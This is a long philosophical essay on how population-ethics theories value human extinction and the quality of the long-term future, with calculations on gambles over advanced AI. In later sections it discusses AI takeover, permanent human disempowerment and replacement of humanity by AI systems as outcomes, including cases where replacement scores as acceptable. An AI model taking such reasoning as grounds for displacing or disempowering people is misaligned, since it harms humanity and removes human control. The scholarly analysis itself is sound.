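- In world A, a billion people each have a lifetime welfare of 100.
- World A+ contains the same people and another billion, living somewhere the first group can't reach, with a welfare of 40. Their lives are worth living and they affect nobody else. It is hard to believe that A+ is worse than A, because that would mean it was bad in itself that these people ever lived.
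- In world B, all two billion have a welfare of 80. Compared with A+, the worse-off half gain 40 each and the better-off half lose only 20, so B is both more equal and better in total.

If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B can't be worse than A. Yet most people feel that B is worse, because everyone in it is worse off than everyone in A. Anyone who thinks that adding the extra people made things better faces a harder problem. They must count each step as an improvement, even though repeating the steps leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Parfit wanted a theory that avoids this result. He called it Theory X and admitted that he hadn't found it.

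The repugnant conclusion is about trading quality of life for a larger number of people, and extinction involves no such trade. A planner can reject the conclusion and still think that the loss of a trillion good lives would be terrible. But that planner can't justify the figure of 800 billion life-years by simple addition, because that method leads to the repugnant conclusion.

### Averages and critical levels

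On the average view, one outcome is better than another if everyone who ever lives in it has higher lifetime welfare on average. Greaves and Ord note that a planner who holds this view needn't be indifferent to extinction, because living standards have risen, so further generations at today's level would raise the average for all of history.

Suppose 100 billion people lived before us, each with a lifetime welfare of 30, and the eight billion people alive now have lived 40 years each. If humanity died out today, average lifetime welfare would be 30.7. If everyone alive lived to 80 and a trillion descendants did the same, it would be 75.5. Extinction therefore looks very bad, but the number of lives lost has little effect on the result, because two trillion descendants would raise the average only to 77.6. If the trillion descendants instead had a lifetime welfare of 30, as most of our ancestors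 did, the average would be 30.4, and extinction would look slightly better than survival.

The average view has even stranger results when the population changes in other ways. Kitcher notes in *Parfit's Puzzle* that a world of one or two people would be better than a world of billions if their quality of life were only slightly higher. In a case that Parfit calls "Only France Survives", every nation except the best-off one ceases to exist. This makes the French worse off, but the average can still rise. The view can also favour creating one miserable life over creating several good ones. If 100 people have a welfare level of 80, adding one person at −20 lowers the average to 79.0, whereas adding ten people at 60 lowers it to 78.2.

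Other philosophers have proposed variable-value views, on which extra lives matter less as the population grows. These views resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. They put an upper limit on the value of adding more lives, so a trillion extra lives may add little.

On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed level, which is usually higher than the point at which life is worth living. The planner subtracts that level from each person's welfare and adds up the results. With a critical level of 20, each future life of 80 years contributes 60, and a percentage point of extinction risk is worth about 600 billion life-years instead of 800 billion. With a level of 80, future lives add nothing. With a level just above 80.3, humanity's survival becomes a loss overall, because the trillion descendants' negative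 total outweighs the value of the remaining lives of everyone alive now.

A high critical level makes the repugnant conclusion less troubling, because the enormous population must have lives above that level. But it also means that adding lives worth living can count as a harm. At a critical level of 20, adding a billion people with a welfare of 10 is worse than adding 100 million people with a welfare of −50, who would each have been better off never living.

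According to *Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017), every theory faces some problem like these. Several proofs show that no theory can satisfy all the conditions on certain short lists, even though each condition seems compelling, so choosing a theory means choosing which intuition to give up.

### Counting only the people who exist anyway

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Person-affecting views are attempts to turn this thought into a theory. On one version, presentism, only people who are alive now or have lived count. On another, necessitarianism, the people who count are those who will exist whatever the planner decides. The loss from extinction is then 320 billion life-years, and the trillion descendants who never live add nothing to it.

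Presentism and necessitarianism differ over future people whose existence doesn't depend on the choice. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked the tank, so necessitarianism counts their deaths, but presentism doesn't.

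Most large decisions also change who is born, which creates the non-identity problem. Suppose a country adopts a risky energy policy that raises living standards for a time and causes a catastrophe centuries later. Over those centuries, the policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, until nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. If the victims had lives worth living before the catastrophe, the policy wasn't worse for any of them. A person-affecting planner then has no objection to it on their behalf under either version of the view. Parfit was sure there must be an objection but couldn't explain it. He suggested concealing his conclusion, if possible, from the people who decide on nuclear energy, because they would make better decisions if they falsely believed that such a policy harms its victims.

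AI would change who is born at least as much as an energy policy would. A planner with a person-affecting view therefore gives little weight to extinction that happens after everyone now alive has died, and equally little to anything else AI does to the people living then.

Humanity could also end without anyone being killed. If a virus made everybody sterile, existing people could live out their 40 years, and under presentism the only losses would be their disappointment, their loneliness and the hardship of growing old with no younger workers. In the sterility version of the British experiment, 83 percent of participants ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. They may have had those hardships in mind, but it would be surprising if none of them also cared about the end of humanity.

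Many people also believe in the procreation asymmetry, which holds that there is a duty not to create a person whose life would be miserable, but no duty to create one whose life would be happy. This fits ordinary judgements about having children. Applied to the whole future, it implies that happy descendants add nothing and miserable ones count against survival. If one future life in a hundred were as bad as an ordinary life is good, the future would contain 800 billion life-years of misery, more than the 320 billion life-years that extinction would take from people alive today. The break-even share of such miserable lives is 0.4 percent. Supporters can reply that happy lives may cancel out miserable ones without adding anything more. The future then counts for zero at most, and the loss is again 3.2 billion life-years per percentage point of extinction risk.

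The table shows the value of cutting the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point. The average view is missing because its result, about 0.45 units of average welfare, can't be converted into life-years.

| View | Contribution of a trillion future lives (life-years) | Value of one percentage point (life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 80 trillion | 803 billion |
| Critical level of 20 | 60 trillion | 603 billion |
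| Critical level of 80 | 0 | 3.2 billion |
| Critical level of 90 | −10 trillion | −97 billion |
| Only existing people | 0 | 3.2 billion |
| Asymmetry, 1% of lives miserable | −0.8 trillion | −4.8 billion |

### Why safety outweighs speed on the total view

Some philosophers have in mind populations far larger than a trillion. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers a civilisation that spreads to other stars, and asks what the total view implies about how fast people should develop the necessary technology. His argument starts with four steps.

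1. The nearby universe could support an enormous number of people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours, has about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. All the stars together could therefore support about 10³⁸ simulated people at once.
2. Their lives would be worth living. Bostrom thinks this likely because a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could also provide decent living conditions.
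3. Each life counts in full, however many others there are and whenever it takes place. Bostrom adds that the argument still works if only a significant part of what is good adds up in this way.
4. Every century of delay therefore loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. Without simulated minds, and with 10 billion biological people around each star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives a second.

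On these premises, settling space one second sooner would do more good than any charity. But Bostrom argues that the same premises favor caution over speed, because humanity could lose these lives by never settling space as well as by delaying.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If settled ones would support people for a billion years, a delay of ten years loses one part in 100 million of the total. A one-percentage-point higher chance of existential catastrophe loses one part in 100, as much as a delay of 10 million years. A ten-year delay is therefore worth accepting if it raises the chance of success by more than one in 100 million. Bostrom concludes that someone who accepts the total view should concentrate on reducing existential risk and treat speed as secondary. (Writers who cite the paper often miss this distinction. According to *Astronomical waste*, an online encyclopedia entry,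 they usually use the phrase for the cost of never settling space, whereas Bostrom used it for the cost of delay.)

Weighing a one-percentage-point cut in risk against a 10-million-year delay assumes that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. At Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay would cancel the gain. Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk still holds, since the danger of waiting is part of that risk, but "safety first" no longer implies that delay does almost no harm. The argument also depends on a very long future. If later dangers left a civilisation with 500 years on average instead of a billion, a ten-year delay would lose 2 percent of its value, and speed would matter again.

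Critics who are neutral about creating people reject the third step. Bostrom himself writes that if only existing people count, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive at the time. That would be a very large disaster, but comparable with world poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing extinction risk would no longer take priority over everything else.

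He then argues that people alive today might live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent. A 1 percent chance of living for a billion years adds 10 million years to a person's life expectancy, far more than 40. A planner who counts only existing people would then have a strong reason to avoid extinction and an equally strong reason to hurry, because people die while they wait. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing develops this side of the argument. The argument relies on a person's billionth year being worth about as much as their fortieth, which he left open in 2003. He noted that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, but thought that future technology might turn resources into welfare more effectively.

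Neutrality, the view that creating a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, faces a logical difficulty if "neither better nor worse" means equally good. Creating a child with a good life would then be exactly as good as having no child, and so would creating the same child with an even better life. The two outcomes would therefore be equally good, although the second is plainly better for the child. A defender of neutrality has to say that the outcomes can't be fully compared, or that their ranking depends on which options are available. Either answer makes it difficult to put a single number on the loss from extinction.

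In the first of their studies, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4. The public therefore leans only slightly towards accepting this premise, which is the total view's most important.

### If the future would be bad

On the total view, survival is good only if the future contains more happiness than suffering. Mogensen (2023) reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit returned to this question in his last years and wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Toby Ord also describes what humanity could achieve, without predicting that it will. Bostrom's second step does not show that the future will be good either, because a civilisation that could give everyone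 a good life may not do so.

A planner can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose the probability is q that the 80 trillion future life-years will be as bad as ordinary life is good. The expected value of the future is then (1 − 2q) × 80 trillion. If q is 25 percent, a percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of about 400 billion life-years instead of 800 billion. Once q is slightly above 50 percent, extinction has higher expected welfare than survival.

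Mogensen describes several reasons for pessimism. The philosopher David Benatar holds that human lives aren't worth starting and that it would be better if there were no more people. Todd May, another philosopher, takes seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because people cause so much animal suffering and will probably cause more. Others extend this worry to digital minds, which people might create in huge numbers and treat as tools.

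May's worry can count heavily against human survival without much speculation. On the total view, it does so if the animal suffering involved in supporting a year of human life outweighs the good in that year, even if people are happy. But human extinction would not end the suffering of wild animals, and people who survive might learn to treat animals better. To conclude that extinction would be better, a pessimist about the present must therefore also think that conditions are unlikely to improve and that trying to improve them would achieve less than extinction would.

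### Reasons to survive that don't add up welfare

Some philosophers think extinction would be bad because it would destroy something valuable that already exists, not because of the welfare that would be missing. Mogensen mentions G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, who emphasise the importance of conserving such things. People who love an old forest want it to survive but don't think they must plant as many forests as possible. Frick argues that humanity is valuable in a similar way. If so, someone can be neutral about creating any particular person and still think that humanity should continue.

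On Samuel Scheffler's account, extinction would harm people alive today even if it killed none of them. He imagines that everyone lives out a normal life but no more children are born. He thinks many people would then lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist looking for a cure that will take 50 years would have little reason to continue. Other activities might lose their point less directly, because people value them as part of traditions they expect to outlast them.

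Neither argument gives the planner a number, but both suggest that the loss from extinction doesn't grow in proportion to the population. For example, if conserving humanity matters as much as all the remaining life of everyone alive, a percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to losing 6.4 billion life-years instead of 3.2 billion, whether humanity would have had a trillion descendants or a thousand trillion. These arguments make extinction clearly worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, but they don't require a planner to sacrifice almost everything to prevent extinction.

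They also lead to a different view of what counts as extinction. Mogensen imagines a future without biological humans but with billions of digital minds, copied from people and still similar to them. On the total view, those lives count as much as any others, and so would the lives of conscious AI systems with no human ancestry. A planner who wants to conserve humanity as it exists would care whether the successors resemble us, and would think that an AI had destroyed what mattered if it replaced everyone with happier minds of its own design.

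### What to do when unsure between the views

Each view has at least one consequence that most people find hard to accept, so it would be odd to be certain of any of them. A planner still has to decide, and Greaves and Ord discuss several ways to do so.

The simplest approach is to act on the theory that seems most likely to be true. But someone considering many theories might give the most likely one a probability of only 10 percent, and could then choose an option they are 90 percent sure is much worse than another. Another approach is to follow whichever theory is true, but this doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which one that is.

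Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. The planner multiplies the value of each option on each theory by the probability of that theory, then adds up the results. In their example, the present generation can give up 0.1 percent of its lifetime welfare to reduce the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. They assume that each century has seven billion people and that humanity will otherwise last a million years. The sacrifice is then equivalent to seven million lives. On the total view, the benefit is one 100,000th of 70 trillion lives, or 700 million. The net gain of 693 million lives is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so the planner should make the sacrifice if the total view is more than about 1 percent as likely as the person-affecting view.

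The same method applies to the AI that would double the remaining lives of existing people. The table assumes a planner who splits all their belief between the total view and the view that only existing people count.

| Probability of the total view | Break-even extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 10% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 0.4% |

At 10 percent, the planner is nearly sure that only existing people count, yet accepts a risk of only 3.7 percent. Averaging the two break-even risks would have given 45 percent. As with Weitzman's uncertain discount rates, the case with the largest future dominates the sum. Greaves and Ord show that the same happens when the total view's rival is an average, variable-value or person-affecting view. As the possible future population grows, the value of safety rises without limit on the total view, while the advantage that any of these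 rivals can assign to the risky option stays bounded. If the future is large enough, even a very small probability that the total view is right favours the safer option.

This requires the future to be both possible and large. Under a constant risk of 20 percent a century, the sacrifice in Greaves and Ord's example would save only about 280,000 lives and lose seven million, so even on the total view it would not be justified.

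A theory whose stakes grow in the other direction can also outweigh the total view. Greaves and Ord show that splitting probability among several critical-level views is equivalent to giving it all to one view with an intermediate level, and that a high enough level would reverse their conclusion. Their list of theories doesn't include the procreation asymmetry, which can have the same effect. Suppose one future life in ten is as bad as an ordinary life is good. If a planner gives the asymmetry a probability of 90 percent and the total view 10 percent, the asymmetry contributes −7.2 trillion life-years and the total view contributes 6.4 trillion. Adding 0.32 trillion for people alive today gives a total of −0.48 trillion, which favours extinction.

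A more basic difficulty is how to put different theories on one scale. In an example from Greaves and Ord, four people have a welfare of 50 in one outcome and sixteen people have 25 in another. The second outcome is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view. A planner who finds the two views equally likely seems to have reason to choose the second. But on the average view, the numbers 50 and 25 express only a ranking and a ratio, which 50 million and 25 million would express just as well. If the planner used those larger numbers for the average view, they would choose the first outcome.

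The problem is less serious for the total view and the view that only existing people count. Both treat an extra year for a living person as a benefit, so it is natural to give that year the same value on both, as the table above does. Some philosophers would instead rescale the views to give them equal influence. If the planner made the difference in value between taking and declining the AI gamble the same on both views, the planner would follow the more probable one. A planner who was 90 percent sure that only existing people count would then accept any risk up to 50 percent. Greaves and Ord find that the total view can still dominate under some methods of rescaling, but not all.

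People who reject the total view because of the repugnant conclusion have a further objection to this method. If they give the view any probability at all and add up the stakes, they will have to prefer some enormous population with mediocre lives to a smaller one with excellent lives, even if they think that preference is probably wrong. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject the method.

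One alternative is bargaining between the theories. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) explores giving each theory influence in proportion to its probability. A planner who gives the total view a 10 percent probability might then spend a tenth of a budget on reducing extinction risk for the sake of future generations and the rest on people alive today. This is easier with a budget than with a decision about whether to build a dangerous AI, which can't be divided into tenths, though a bargain could still cover several decisions. For example, those who count only existing people might accept a later date for adopting the AI in return for more spending on medical research in the meantime.

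## Survival against the quality of the future

Theories of population disagree about how much a long future is worth, but most allow that it could go well or badly. In the calculations so far, survival has usually led to one fixed future, such as a trillion ordinary lives or a run of centuries like this one. A planner may also be able to change how good that future is. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is at each time, not in whether there is a future.

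### The future as a curve

Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, compares such changes by plotting the value of humanity per year against time. The area under the curve, up to when humanity ends, is the value of the whole future. Ord doesn't discount later value. His method works for any theory that can assign value to particular times and add it up, so it fits the total view but not the view that ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives.

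Suppose humanity's value is 1 a year today, rises to 10 within a few centuries and stays there until humanity ends, a million years from now. The area under this curve is about 10 million. A planner can enlarge it by extending the curve, raising it, or shifting it to the left so that humanity reaches the same points sooner. The table applies Ord's formulas to this example and adds a row for extending the curve.

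| Change | Value added | If the future lasts ten times as long | If later years are worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything a year sooner, same end date | 9 | 9 | 99 |
| Everything a year sooner, including the end | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10,000 extra years at the end | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1 more in every year | 100,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Every year 1 percent better | 100,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
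| Chance of surviving the near future up by 1 percent (80 to 80.8) | 100,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

Getting everywhere a year sooner replaces one year at today's level with one year at the final level, however long the future is. Even that small gain requires the end date to stay put, as it would if the ageing of the sun set it. If humanity will instead end by inventing something that kills everyone, faster progress brings the end forward too. A permanent speed-up then does real damage. Going through the same history 1 percent faster and ending 1 percent sooner loses about 100,000, as much as a 1 percent fall in the chance of survival. (Moving faster can still help if it skips some of the danger, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk.)

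Economic growth from AI therefore looks unimportant on this curve if ordinary growth would eventually have made people equally rich. Reaching every level 30 years sooner adds about 270 units out of 10 million. Like Bostrom in *Astronomical Waste*, Ord finds that faster progress rarely matters as much as survival if the future is long.

Raising the curve by 1 percent forever is as good as a 1 percent better chance of survival, but it is hard to find anything that would raise it forever. A scientist usually brings a discovery forward by only a few years, because somebody else would have made it later. Ord applies the same test, whether it would have happened later anyway, to farming, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world. Preventing extinction passes easily, because nobody can undo extinction later. A trajectory change can compete only if something makes it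 permanent.

### Maxipok and the premise it needs

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which he restated in 2013. Under this rule, someone acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule treats all OK outcomes alike. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that this makes sense only if likely futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one very good, and nothing people do can produce a future in between. Bostrom wrote that existential risk is a less useful concept if the value of futures varies continuously. He suggested that it may not, because many sufficiently good civilisations would over time "asymptote to the optimal track".

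The paper tests the rule on an invented choice. Terrorists could soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and a strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1 percent to zero. It would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse for ever, which would lower the value of the future by 5 percent. If the future is worth 100 without the government, the expected values are:

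- without it, 0.99 × 100 = 99
- with it, 1.00 × 95 = 95

Extra safety adds 1 and lower quality subtracts 5, so the government is a bad bargain, yet maxipok recommends it.

A defender of maxipok could reply that this case is unrepresentative. The political changes most likely to last forever might be far worse than a 5 percent loss, and a future that keeps less than a tenth of its possible value counts as an existential catastrophe. Following maxipok would then mean trying to prevent most of the changes that matter. How many important changes it would leave out depends on how many lasting changes cause only moderate losses.

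### Survival times quality

In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the quality of the future may deserve as much attention as survival. He writes the future's expected value as S × F, where S is the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the essay, sets the scale. A future better than 99.99 percent of those we might get is worth 100, the extinction of all life that originated on Earth is worth 0, and "nearly worthless" means within 0.1 points of zero.

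MacAskill's illustration puts S at 80 percent and F at 10.

| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| All risk removed | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Best feasible quality | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Both | 100% | 100 | 100 |

Removing the 20 percent risk of extinction adds 2 points, while perfecting the quality of the future adds 72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 would do as much good as removing the whole risk. The separate gains of 2 and 72 make up 74 of the 92 missing points, and the other 18 require both changes. If the quality were already perfect, the same risk would remove 20 points instead of 2, so improving the future also makes survival more valuable.

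The ratio of 36 depends heavily on F, which is a guess. In the supplement's least favourable case, with S at 65 percent and F at 50, the shortfall in quality is only 1.9 times as large a problem as the risk to survival. With S at 99 percent and F at 1, it is 9,801 times as large.

The supplement also argues that 2 points may be too many, because a world that needs saving is probably worse. Suppose it is equally likely that our world is well run, with a 2 percent risk and an F of 19, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and an F of 1. The average risk is still 20 percent and the average F is still 10. But if people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that they live in the badly run world, so the future they save has an expected value of only 1.9. Removing all the risk then adds 0.38 points instead of 2. The correlation could also run the other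 way. If good algorithms can get much more out of each computer than anyone now knows, dangerous AI will arrive faster, but each computer could also support more value. Forethought finds the first argument stronger but calls the matter debatable.

F affects the break-even risk only when the gamble on AI changes F, so a low F does not by itself justify the gamble. If F is 10 on both paths, it cancels out of the break-even formula. An AI that raised F from 10 to 12.5 would justify a catastrophe risk of up to 1 − 10/12.5, or 20 percent. If building the AI in a hurry lowered F from 10 to 9, the planner should decline even if there were no risk of catastrophe.

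### Why a near-best future might be hard to reach

A world with an F of 10 could still be wonderful. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live at peace on a restored Earth, free to live as they like. They argue that even this could fall far short of the best feasible future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill count one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and near-term extinction is better than having the other for certain. Suppose extinction is worth 0 points, the common-sense utopia 10 and the best future 100. A planner who could have the utopia for certain should then give it up for any gamble with more than a 10 percent chance of the best future, even if everyone dies otherwise, so the break-even risk of extinction is 90 percent. Few people would take that gamble, and Moorhouse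 and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious even for a 60–40 gamble. This reluctance could be evidence that the utopia is worth much more than 10 points, or it could be a failure to imagine how good the future could get.

Their argument for the low figure is that a single flaw can destroy most of a future's value. Many past societies kept slaves and saw nothing wrong with it. Today tens of billions of farmed animals a year live in misery, which may outweigh most of the gains in human welfare. Later societies could make equally large mistakes about:

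- digital minds, which people might own like software, or to which they might give so many votes that humans lose control
- welfare, if people filled the future with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge also matter, or the reverse
- space, if whoever arrives first claims other star systems and uses them badly
- size, since on the total view a civilisation confined to one solar system misses almost everything

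Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future behaves like a product of many such factors. If a society scores 80 percent on each of ten factors, the product is 11 percent. The average is still 80 percent, so the pessimism comes largely from multiplying the scores. Several of the mistakes also count as mistakes only under conflicting moral views, so no future can contain them all. But whichever view is right, the people in charge could act on a different one without noticing.

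### Whether early choices about AI could last

Even if a near-best future is hard to reach, present generations can do little to make one more likely unless their choices persist. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could make them persist, because it would remove two of the causes that have always undone political orders: rulers die, and they can't choose what the next generation will want.

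Suppose one country, or an alliance, dominates the world after building such AI and wants its constitution to last forever. It could train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build every military and police robot to obey that AI. It could store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident destroys them all, and restart the original from time to time to check whether the versions in use have drifted from their purpose. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's machines. Leaders might also live indefinitely, or design new minds that approve of the regime, so that it would need no secret police.

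Settling space could also give early values a lasting influence. Star systems are so far apart that a small group might be able to defend one against a much stronger attacker. If so, the first division of territory could last as long as the stars do, and the values each group held then would shape its share.

The essay estimates that events this century will resolve about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the chance of lock-in this century at least as high as that of extinction. These are judgements, and there is no record of AI-enforced constitutions to check them against. Enforcing a constitution permanently would require AI that keeps its goals unchanged for millennia, which engineers cannot yet reliably build. If they learn how, they will also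 have solved much of the problem of AI takeover, so permanent human regimes are most likely in futures where the risks to survival have been handled well.

### Correction, decay and a ceiling on value

The most direct objection is Bostrom's hope that good civilisations converge on the best path. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) concedes that a narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Later generations could likewise aim for a good future. They might also be so rich that they run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on doing good.

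*Beyond Existential Risk* answers that wealth may not have this effect. A thousand people who each want to be the richest could use any amount of it, and others could keep spending theirs on temples to their god. A dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. These replies show that correction could fail, but not that it usually will. Suppose survivors have a one-half chance of correcting course and reaching 90, and otherwise stay at 10. F is then 50, so with S at 80 percent, the shortfall in quality accounts for a loss of 40 points and the risk to survival for a loss of 10. Quality still matters more, but by a factor of 4 instead of 36.

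Other sceptics doubt that anyone can influence the far future except by preventing extinction, because they expect the effects of everything else to fade. In the original illustration, an improvement in quality must retain at least a thirty-sixth of its full value over the whole future to match removing all extinction risk. If value were spread evenly over a million years, a reform that lasted 10,000 years would retain only a hundredth.

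But anyone who thinks that only extinction has lasting effects has to dismiss more than trajectory changes. Forethought points out that an AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own, which would continue after humanity. Calling this a lasting loss therefore means judging the quality of a distant future. Someone could argue that human societies resemble each other far more than any of them would resemble an AI's, which would make the AI case easier to judge than, say, whether America or China should dominate. That position is reasonable, but it is a claim about how much human futures differ, and it abandons the general claim that only extinction has lasting effects.

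A third objection is that value has a ceiling. If the common-sense utopia is already near it, F might be 90, in which case the expected loss is 18 points from the risk to survival and only 8 from the shortfall in quality. This fits the reluctance to gamble a utopia away. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that the ceiling would have to fall in a convenient range, well above the present world but low enough for most futures to reach. A ceiling would also make the value of helping people today depend on how many happy aliens exist elsewhere.

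The paper's most serious reply is that the badness of suffering appears to have no limit, even if the value of happiness does. Doubling a vast population in agony seems to make things about twice as bad, however large the population already is. A civilisation could in principle fill the roughly 10²² star systems within reach with misery. A planner who caps the good at about the level of one happy solar system but doesn't cap the bad would then want humanity to die out if the chance of that worst case exceeded about one in 10²². Few people who want to cap the good would accept this, and they can avoid it only by capping the bad as well.

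Another possible defence of Maxipok is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, in which case futures are worth either close to 100 or close to zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic about this premise. In one survey it cites, over half of respondents rated the most intense experience of their lives at least twice as intense as the second most intense. This is some evidence that the best experiences far exceed the rest, though a factor of two is far less than a factor of thousands. Even if the premise holds, different groups may control different parts of space. If those who use resources best get 30 percent of them, the future is worth about 30, and raising their share to 31 percent adds a point without preventing any catastrophe.

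MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that it is unclear what anyone could do to raise F. A company or foundation can stockpile masks or fund AI safety research on its own, but rules for space or digital minds need governments to agree. Work started now may also come too late if superintelligence arrives within a few years. Forethought estimates that the shortfall in quality is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk to survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, yet it concludes only that the two are at least of comparable priority. This conclusion is far weaker than the product of the estimates would imply, which suggests that they should be given little weight.

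MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best future looks like, so he recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views flourish and major decisions remain open. This often means delaying major decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, and treaties that lapse unless countries renew them. It also proposes extending the priority given to existential risk to any event if decisions surrounding it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent.

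### Three different losses from AI

Failure in the S × F model covers AI takeover as well as extinction, on the assumption that both lead to a nearly worthless future. With AI, that assumption merges three outcomes:

- extinction, in which everyone dies and nothing with welfare follows
- permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but never again control anything important
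- replacement, in which humanity dies out and AI systems, which may have welfare of their own, continue without it

The break-even risk depends on which of these failures the planner expects. The table applies the earlier formula, (W₁ − W₀) / (W₁ − D), to the example of 100 against 150, with D as the value of failure. The last two columns add the 1,000 units of later welfare that humanity would have on either path if it survived and stayed in control. The values for each failure are invented.

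| If the gamble fails | Value to people alive now | Break-even risk | Value including later welfare | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 33% | 0 | 4.3% |
| Comfortable disempowerment, with nothing of value after this century | 80 | 71% | 80 | 4.7% |
| Replacement by AI systems with half the later welfare humanity would have had | 0 | 33% | 500 | 7.7% |

Disempowerment is much better than extinction for people alive today, but almost as bad for a planner who cares about the long run. Replacement is as bad as extinction for the people it kills, but better on the total view because it preserves part of the future's value.

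The break-even extinction risk depends on whether the AI systems feel anything and, if they do, how well they fare. If they suffer as much as people would have flourished, the break-even risk falls to 2.3 percent. If their later welfare is worth the full 1,000, it rises to 33 percent. At 1,100 it reaches 100 percent, so the planner would accept the certain replacement of humanity. A planner who wants to conserve humanity itself would reject that replacement.

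The expected loss from AI replacing humanity is also smaller if we expect less from human futures. If survivors would reach only 10 points on MacAskill's scale and an AI civilisation would reach 4, a 20 percent risk of replacement lowers the expected value by 1.2 points, compared with 2 if the AI civilisation were worth zero. People who expect little from humanity therefore can't simply assume that an AI future is worth close to zero by comparison.

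The value of preventing human extinction also depends on whether another civilisation would replace ours. If a pandemic killed only humans, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space at about one half. If such successors were as good as we are, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75 percent less than if nobody replaced us. An AI that spread through space would leave no room for these successors. If it felt nothing and valued nothing worthwhile, the outcome would be worse than an empty world, because the AI would take resources that others might have used well.

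Valuing all three outcomes at zero can make a planner too cautious, while ignoring the ones that aren't extinction makes the planner too bold. Suppose, counting only people alive now, that the safer path is worth 100, and that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, a 20 percent chance of comfortable disempowerment worth 80, and a 60 percent chance of success worth 150. The expected value of AI is 106, slightly better than the safer path. If disempowerment is valued at zero, the expected value falls to 90, and the planner chooses the safer path. A planner who considered only the risk of extinction, and counted everything else as success, would get 120.

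## Whether expected welfare is the right rule for a gamble with extinction

The calculations so far have ranked choices by expected welfare, a rule that treats some very different events as equally bad. Suppose a virus will either kill exactly a tenth of the world's eight billion people, chosen at random, or have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise do no harm. The expected number of deaths is 800 million in both cases, and each person has the same one-in-ten chance of dying. Jones therefore treats the two alike, but many people find the chance of extinction worse.

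One reason to find a chance of extinction worse is the loss of later generations, but on the total view expected welfare already includes that loss. Someone who counts only people alive now, and still finds a chance of extinction worse than an option with the same expected welfare, disagrees with the rule itself.

### Catastrophe aversion and shared fates

A catastrophe-averse planner prefers a narrower spread of possible losses when the average loss is the same. For example, the planner might score how bad each outcome is by squaring the share of people who die. A certain loss of 10 percent of people then has a score of 0.01, while a 10 percent chance of losing everyone has an expected score of 0.1, ten times as bad.

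This is harder than it looks to justify by the welfare of people alive now. If a tenth of people died, the 7.2 billion survivors would grieve and have fewer workers to run hospitals and farms, whereas extinction would leave nobody to suffer the after-effects. Frick's argument for conserving humanity itself is better, because humanity would survive a smaller disaster.

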